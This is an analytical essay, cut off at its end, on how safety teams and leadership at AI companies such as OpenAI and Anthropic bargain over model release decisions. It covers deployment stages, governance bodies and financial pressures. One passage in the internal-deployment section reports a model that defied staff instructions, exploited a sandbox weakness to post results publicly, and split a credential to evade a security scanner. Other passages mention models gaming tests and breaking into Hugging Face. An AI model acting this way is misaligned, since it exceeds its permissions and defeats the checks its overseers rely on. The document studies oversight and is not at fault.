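# How safety teams bargain with leadership over AI release decisions

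## What is decided when a model is released, and who takes part?

A company that develops large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), must decide whether to release each new model, when, and on what conditions. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, to everyone or to chosen users. The go/no-go decision is the formal choice between releasing the model and holding it back.

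Before that decision, some of the company's employees test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. They or their close colleagues also build the safeguards that lower the risk: training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring, access limits and security. Together, these employees are the safety team, even if they work in different departments. Leadership means the chief executive and the senior research and product executives, who set release dates and make the final decision.

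Several companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules on dangerous abilities, safeguards and who makes decisions. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, until it has "sufficiently" reduced the associated risks, a word that leaves a lot of room for disagreement. At the upper threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

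### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Other companies define the stages differently but follow much the same order, and changing course tends to become harder as a model moves through them.

Training comes first. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. A safety team can change a lot at this stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists proposals that OpenAI published in September 2026 for the RL stage. They include checking the training tasks by hand as well as with AI agents, penalising models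 that exploit flaws in a test, and storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can edit them later. While a run is still being planned, such a request takes some engineering time and compute (the computing power used to train and run a model), but no customers are waiting for the model yet.

Stopping a large training run after it has started is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security rules for research brought significant costs and delays. A second halt followed in September, after a model in training got past its network restrictions through a configuration flaw. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account.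 Anthropic delayed a run before it started, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, chief executive Dario Amodei still calls six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees use the model for real work, and it may have access to the company's code, its chat system and the internet. From this point the model is useful to the company even if it is never released to the public, so a safety team that asks for a pause is asking colleagues to give up a tool.

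Internal use also produces evidence that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead submitted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the benchmark's instructions directed. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

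OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

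OpenAI concludes that a company should deploy in small steps, since no fixed set of tests can cover everything. That seems right, but the GitHub episode also shows the drawback of learning this way. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, yet other participants had already copied the method, and six later record entries cite it. The harm was trivial in this case. If the output had been more dangerous, a safety team that waited for evidence from internal use would have had better evidence, but too late to prevent the harm.

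Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully companies handle this stage. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think companies have often lacked internal safeguards. But OpenAI says that since the summer of 2026 it has monitored all internal deployments in which a model uses tools.

Testing before release overlaps with internal use and intensifies as the launch approaches. Staff measure the near-final model against the thresholds, and external evaluators (organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety work) may get access too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days where they used to get weeks. If the results are bad, the company can still change the model's filters, who can use it or how it is monitored. Changing the model itself means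 going back to training, and by then product staff may have planned a launch around the release date. This is one reason some evaluators want outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, goes further and argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable and badly aligned model could do damage during training or internal tests.

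A company can choose a staged release, in which it first limits who can use the model or which functions they can use, and widens access later. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release and gave the model to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences. It also published a 244-page system card, a document reporting the model's abilities, test results and risks. While a model has few users, the company can tighten the terms or withdraw it without much disruption.

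After general release, a company can no longer change course easily. It can still add filters or roll back to an older version, as long as the model runs on its own servers. But customers will have built products on the model, and nobody can undo what users have already learned from it or done with it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot withdraw the model.

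### Who takes part

On the safety side, evaluation staff measure what the model can do, and red-team staff try to make it misbehave or get round its protections. Safeguards staff build those protections, and alignment staff work to make the model itself behave as its developers intend, even without filters. Their findings may support different release decisions. For example, an evaluator may report a dangerous ability while a safeguards engineer reports a filter that blocks most attempts to use it.

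Research leaders control the training runs and much of the compute. Product leaders are responsible for launch dates and customers. Security leaders protect the weights from theft and keep models off the internet during testing, which often makes them allies of the safety team. Legal staff explain what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, compares the company's practices with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Policy staff deal with governments. The chief executive hears from all of them, and the board of directors oversees the chief executive.

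At OpenAI, safety findings reach leadership through the internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. Leadership may approve or reject these, and going ahead against the safety team's recommendation is an override. A committee of the board oversees the process, and OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders from different functions, so the safety and leadership sides do not correspond neatly to departments, and some of the people who judge the evidence also run other parts of the company.

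Team names don't reliably show who does what. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards, work that would directly inform release decisions. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post relaying a Financial Times report, states that OpenAI had folded the Preparedness team into other groups by August 2026. The work may continue after such a change, but there may no longer be a single manager whose whole job is to bring its results to leadership.

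### The terms they can settle

The same trained model can become several different products, so the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. One version answers anyone's questions with strict filters, while another does security work for a few vetted companies with most filters off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for release because the company had concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking ability. A refusal is often a delay. OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

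The two sides can negotiate over at least eight things:

- The release date, including whether it moves if testing overruns.
- The testing time, meaning how many days testers get with a model close to the final version.
- The threshold, both the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards and the test result that counts as reaching it.
- The safeguards, and how much proof leadership wants that they work.
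- Who gets access, from the general public down to a handful of named partners.
- Which functions the company switches off, such as running code or browsing the internet.
- What the company publishes about the tests, the risks and the failures.
- How much staff and compute safety work receives.

Safety teams and leadership can trade these terms against one another. A safety team that has run out of testing time might accept the launch date if leadership agrees to a shorter list of users, and a product leader who wants a wide launch might accept heavier monitoring in exchange. Monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run a model rather than train it). Anthropic combined several terms in its November 2026 announcements. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced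 AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help to research its successors, and the transfer of technical employees to safety and security work.

The thresholds can also change. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was looking to revise its framework in August 2026, weeks after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A company can even negotiate with outside evaluators over what is published. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research works inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its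 conclusions.

### What "bargaining" means here

Bargaining here means that two sides who need each other and share some aims settle terms that neither can impose without losing something. Leadership can order a release over the safety team's objections, but it then lacks the team's confidence, and some of the team may leave. The safety team can refuse to endorse a release, but it may lose goodwill that it will need for the next model. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. They call what a party gets if it walks away its outside option. Both ideas apply to a company where the people with the right to decide did not run the tests.

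The aims of safety teams and leadership overlap, and each side can care about both safety and money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that a leading company can pull others towards better practice but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. This is a chief executive's account of his own motives, so it warrants the usual skepticism.

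Many of the people involved would not call this bargaining. OpenAI's documents use the terms recommendations, reviews and oversight, and an evaluator who reports a test result may think of it as a measurement. Sometimes that is the better description. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It then ran further evaluations and concluded by 1 September that Astra had. More tests could have settled a disagreement between colleagues about that question in August, but they would not settle whether a small risk justifies a month's delay when colleagues already accept the same results.

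In practice, questions of evidence are mixed with competing interests. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. If this makes test results doubtful, someone has to decide whether the doubt counts for or against release, and people's interests affect that choice.

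### How far to trust the sources

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people with a stake in them. Company documents are the most detailed source, but leadership controls what goes into them. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is unusually frank about what the model did, but it leaves out who asked for the pause and whether anyone opposed it.

Press reports fill some of that gap, often with anonymous sources. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and that Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". With that many sources, the claim is unlikely to be invented, but the number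 doesn't show how common the view is among thousands of employees.

Court filings can make internal records public, but a complaint is one party's allegation until a court has tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports on California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which no court has yet tested. The state's attorney general alleges that there were about 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

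Former employees can describe undocumented meetings, but they have no direct knowledge of what happened after they left, and those who left in protest are not a representative sample of staff. If an evaluator asks for a week's delay to a launch and a manager agrees, the delay will probably never appear in any of these sources. The public record is therefore likely to make the relationship between safety teams and leadership look more hostile than it usually is.

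## Who has the formal power to stop a release?

OpenAI's safety team has no formal power to stop a release. It can recommend holding a model back, but the chief executive or their chosen delegate makes the decision, and only the board can overrule it. Anthropic has divided the decision between two executives. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft give it to councils or senior executives, and xAI has published little about who makes it.

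### OpenAI's procedure

The fullest public account of OpenAI's procedure is the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, though current practice may differ from it in places. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, ideally a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

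The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do (even if only employees will use it), and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

Staff then run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The advisory group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

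The framework doesn't name the team that writes this report, and it is no longer obvious which team would. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the reported breakup of its Preparedness team and says the team remains. This matters because whoever writes the report chooses how to present the evidence that everyone else relies on.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the risk that remains and any limits to the information. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. Under the framework, the group must try to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while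 still reducing the risk, but leadership has no duty to accept them.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the go/no-go decision, can accept the residual risk, and is responsible for providing the resources for safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. In OpenAI's words, the group has no ability to "filibuster", that is, to block a decision by dragging out its review. The framework has a fast track for urgent risks but no minimum time for an ordinary review. If the group is still waiting for test results on the planned launch day, leadership can decide without them.

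OpenAI's promise to reduce the risks of a High model "sufficiently" before release still applies in that situation. The advisory group assesses whether the company has kept the promise, but leadership can reject the assessment.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says this is meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. The short terms also mean that a member who opposes an important launch must be reappointed within a year to stay in the group, possibly by the person who wanted the launch. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them.

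In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered release, so "may" leaves some doubt about whether it still does. One harmless explanation is that, with a safety review at every stage of development, the group may not need to see every review.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a stricter default. If a model's residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy it unless further safeguards reduce the risk to that level. When OpenAI does deploy a model, it documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The advisory group's recommendations inform this justification, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

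OpenAI's board oversees release decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, which was formed in May 2024 to make recommendations. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but leadership's decision stands if the board does nothing.

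### What the attorneys general added

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. OpenAI then turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which they set out in a memorandum of understanding and a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, assesses how well OpenAI has kept to the concessions.

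The most important concession is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. The nonprofit also kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and can remove them.

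The committee could already delay a release before the restructuring, but that power is no longer purely an internal arrangement, because OpenAI has made commitments to two state governments. Those agreements also rule out a director's argument that a delay would cost too much revenue.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that in many other cases it asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was testifying in court and gave specific details, so his account deserves some weight. The public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

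One complaint in Not For Private Gain is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation. Kolter is the only director who sits on only the nonprofit's board. The agreements require at least one more such director within a year, but after ten months OpenAI hadn't named one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

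The committee's members all work part-time, and the critics also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to oversee the corporation. They note that OpenAI hasn't published the contract terms that define a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the committee's power extends. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the break-in.

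Many of these complaints are about missing information, which doesn't prove that oversight has failed. The committee may have staff that OpenAI hasn't announced. The overlap between the boards is a stronger objection. To halt a release, most nonprofit directors would have to act against a company they also direct. The mission-only rule is supposed to solve this problem, but outsiders can't easily check what a director actually considered.

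OpenAI's two frameworks also differ in legal force. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework. But that framework leaves out some of the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain describes this as a retreat. OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Even if so, the company's more demanding promises are in the document with weaker legal backing.

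The Preparedness Framework is out of date as well. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, and in September 2026 the text was 17 months old. By then OpenAI had promised an update. The framework still doesn't mention the committee's power under the agreements to stop a deployment. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the critics object that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without first updating the framework to specify them.

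### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given more power to a second executive. The details below describe the policy as it stood in 2025. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and has changed it since, so these details may not match the rules in force in December 2026.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on the model's abilities and a Safeguards Report on its protections. Both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, who together decided whether the model required stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were good enough. On a plain reading, either of them could have blocked a release by refusing to approve it. OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's, but nobody below its chief executive has that power.

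In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to overrule than a middle manager, so his approval counts for more. But Kaplan also had a senior role in producing the models whose releases he checked under the policy.

If the two executives decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the Safeguards Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trust had no direct power over a model, but trustees who objected to a release could tell the board, which could overrule or replace the chief executive. The trustees could also elect different directors, but that would take much longer than most launch schedules allow. So the trust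 is better placed to influence who runs the company than to stop a particular release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This was stricter than the arrangement at OpenAI, where leadership makes the final decision about its own rules unless the board intervenes.

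### The six companies compared

The other four companies' frameworks give less detail about procedure. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a threshold goes on general release only after a company governance body accepts its safety case. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, staff send senior executives a recommendation arguing, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Under Meta's framework, a leadership team could approve a model, request more tests or require more safeguards. xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers but didn't clearly explain who would decide whether to release a model.

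The OpenAI row gives the procedure under the April 2025 framework and the restructuring agreements. The other rows are based on 2025 documents, which the companies may have replaced.

| Company | Who writes the safety report? | Who recommends? | Who decides? | Who can reverse the decision? | What happens if they disagree or time runs out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff (no team named) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | Leadership can decide without the group, and its decision stands unless the board or committee acts |
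| Anthropic (2025) | Staff who assess the model | The same staff, in their report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its authority over the chief executive | No release without the required safeguards or an approved substitute |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, as a safety case | Unclear | A company governance body | Unclear | No general release until the body accepts the safety case |
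| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | The same teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Unclear | No release while the company rates the risk as high |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff | Staff, who make the case for release | Senior executives or their delegates | Unclear, though the board has oversight | No release of a high-risk model until the executives approve |
| xAI (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

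The defaults in the last column look stricter at Google DeepMind and Microsoft than at OpenAI, because someone at those two companies has to approve the evidence before a model is released. The difference may be small in practice if the executives who approve the evidence also want to launch, since they can end the wait at any time.

### How outside reviewers rate the procedures

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For every criterion, the reviewers gave each company a percentage score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

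Among the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers decision rights, was 20%. The reviewers calculated that a hypothetical company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, the highest figure in any of the four areas. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new science.

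The median score on the criterion for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who has the final decision or a veto.

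These percentages are good evidence that the published rules are vague, but much weaker evidence of how any company would behave in a real dispute. The reviewers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They acknowledge both limits and that scoring involves subjective judgment. They based the criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the reviewers, so a company that disagrees with his view of risk management will score badly. The scores also predate the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

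### Is a power to recommend weak?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say that someone has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse course, and have something to lose if they fail to act. A power to recommend doesn't count as control. They compare control with a rocket launch, in which each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown without the objector having to win an argument.

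By that standard, OpenAI's advisory group has no control. Leadership could reject a unanimous recommendation, and the public might never find out, because the framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results and its reasons for a major deployment, but not what the group recommended. The group's members may also ask for less than they want if they expect leadership to refuse.

Leadership takes a risk when it rejects a written recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the reports its safety advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an engineer could compare the summary with the released product. The board committee can demand the full record, and the directors must judge it by OpenAI's mission alone. If the model later causes harm, the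 rejected warning could become evidence in court.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to decide whether a major model ships. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro reported, may matter more because the attorney general's office that filed it also negotiated the restructuring memorandum.

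Kolter's testimony partly supports the reply. If simple requests for data often delayed models, a body can slow a release without ordering anyone to stop. But he was describing a board committee that could have ordered a halt if leadership had ignored its questions. The Safety Advisory Group can't order one itself. Its recommendations probably influence leadership mainly when leadership expects the board committee to read them and act, so the doubts about that committee's staff and independence are also reasons to doubt the group's influence.

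One argument against giving the safety team a veto is that a group blamed for harmful releases but not credited for useful ones has a reason to refuse too often. For example, it might block a model that would help hospitals find weaknesses in their networks. Somebody has to weigh such benefits against the risks, and OpenAI's rule against filibustering prevents one committee from avoiding the question forever. This is a reasonable argument for letting leadership make the final decision, but it doesn't justify keeping the advice secret or letting leadership choose all the advisers.

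Rosenbacke and colleagues propose changes that a company could begin without giving anyone a veto. Before acting on any consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. If leadership overrode a warning, the record would name the person responsible. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release, and eventually a law would make the arrangement binding.

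They also set a test for any company that claims to have someone who can block a release. The company should be able to identify a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI would partly pass. Its framework has a date, and Kolter has testified to two formally requested delays, but the framework names a role ("the CEO or a person designated by them") and the company hasn't published a record of either delay.

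Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record can fail too. If it can't lead to correction or sanction, "the name is decoration". Staff might also log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't want companies to compete over how many releases they stop, and they consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure. OpenAI hasn't published that number for its advisory group, or the number of recommendations that leadership has rejected. Even zero rejections would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that leadership always listens or that the group recommends only what it expects leadership to accept.

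## What does each side gain or lose from a delay?

Leadership loses sales as soon as a release is delayed, and may lose customers to a rival. The delay may prevent an accident, but nobody can show afterwards that it did. Safety staff lose less by waiting and could take some of the blame for an accident. But many of them own shares in the company, so they can also have a financial reason to favour release.

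### What leadership loses by waiting

If Anthropic delays a new model, it loses the extra sales that model would have brought in, and any customers who leave while they wait. Its existing sales continue, because customers keep using the old models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or about $180 million a day.

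In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares, Anthropic acknowledges that many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending whenever they like. Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its own spending. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the company's commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, much of it under deals that it can't cancel. One of these, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or about $100 million a day, once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

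Anthropic has to pay those bills with or without a delay, and it can use the computing power for research or older models in the meantime. But the bills stay the same when revenue disappoints. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and make a default more likely. A two-week delay would fall far short of causing that, since Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

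Losing ground to a rival probably worries executives more than losing two weeks of extra sales. thezvi considers Anthropic's third-quarter growth of "only" 45% disappointing, and blames it partly on models that users disliked and partly on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Neither account is conclusive, because some observers blame the time of year for Anthropic's slower quarter, and OpenAI, which declined to comment, was trying to raise money. Still, both suggest that customers move quickly to the better model, and an executive who believes this will be nervous about even a short delay.

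Launches also compete for attention. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, while Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* covers both announcements in one story. A company that delays a launch by even a week may lose press coverage to a competitor.

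Some politicians add an argument about competition between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was rejecting a pause in AI development, a much bigger step than holding back one model for 14 days, but the same argument can make any delay sound unpatriotic.

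### What changes when the company has public shareholders

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Leadership can now see investors' reaction to its decisions in the share price every trading day. But shareholders can do little beyond selling. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board.

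Investors can still influence the founders through the share price. The founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They sold just over 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion, so almost all of that wealth still depends on the price. A lower price also makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling new shares.

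According to the prospectus, Anthropic's leadership has some legal room to be careful. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore defend a delay that costs shareholders money. They could also defend a risky release by pointing to shareholders' returns. OpenAI's directors could not defend a risky release that way, because their rule allows them to consider only the mission.

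Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might get them wrong. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

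The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how a company will behave. A company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue if the risk comes true, so lawyers have good reason to list as many as they can. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, similarly notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is still unusually long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38. Anthropic's actions in November are better evidence. It announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in the same month as its listing, when it had good reason to please investors.

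### Why leadership might want to wait anyway

Releasing too early can be expensive too. Anthropic warns that some abilities may come to light only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense" (quoted in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic, 2026). It could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Anthropic thinks even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

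Leaders also worry about their company's reputation, although customers may forgive quickly. If what OpenAI told investors is right, its growth sped up when it launched Astra, less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. The company did lose time because of the break-in, when it paused training in August.

One company's accident can hurt its competitors. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Every company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But each company also has less reason to wait, because the one that delays bears the full loss while its rivals get part of the benefit.

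Some lab leaders also sincerely fear AI, and a wish to sell products seems unlikely to be the only reason for their warnings. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

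Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The same company could be doing both, and a leader can sincerely fear AI but still want to launch on time if a delay seems to mean that someone less careful gets ahead.

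### What safety staff gain and lose

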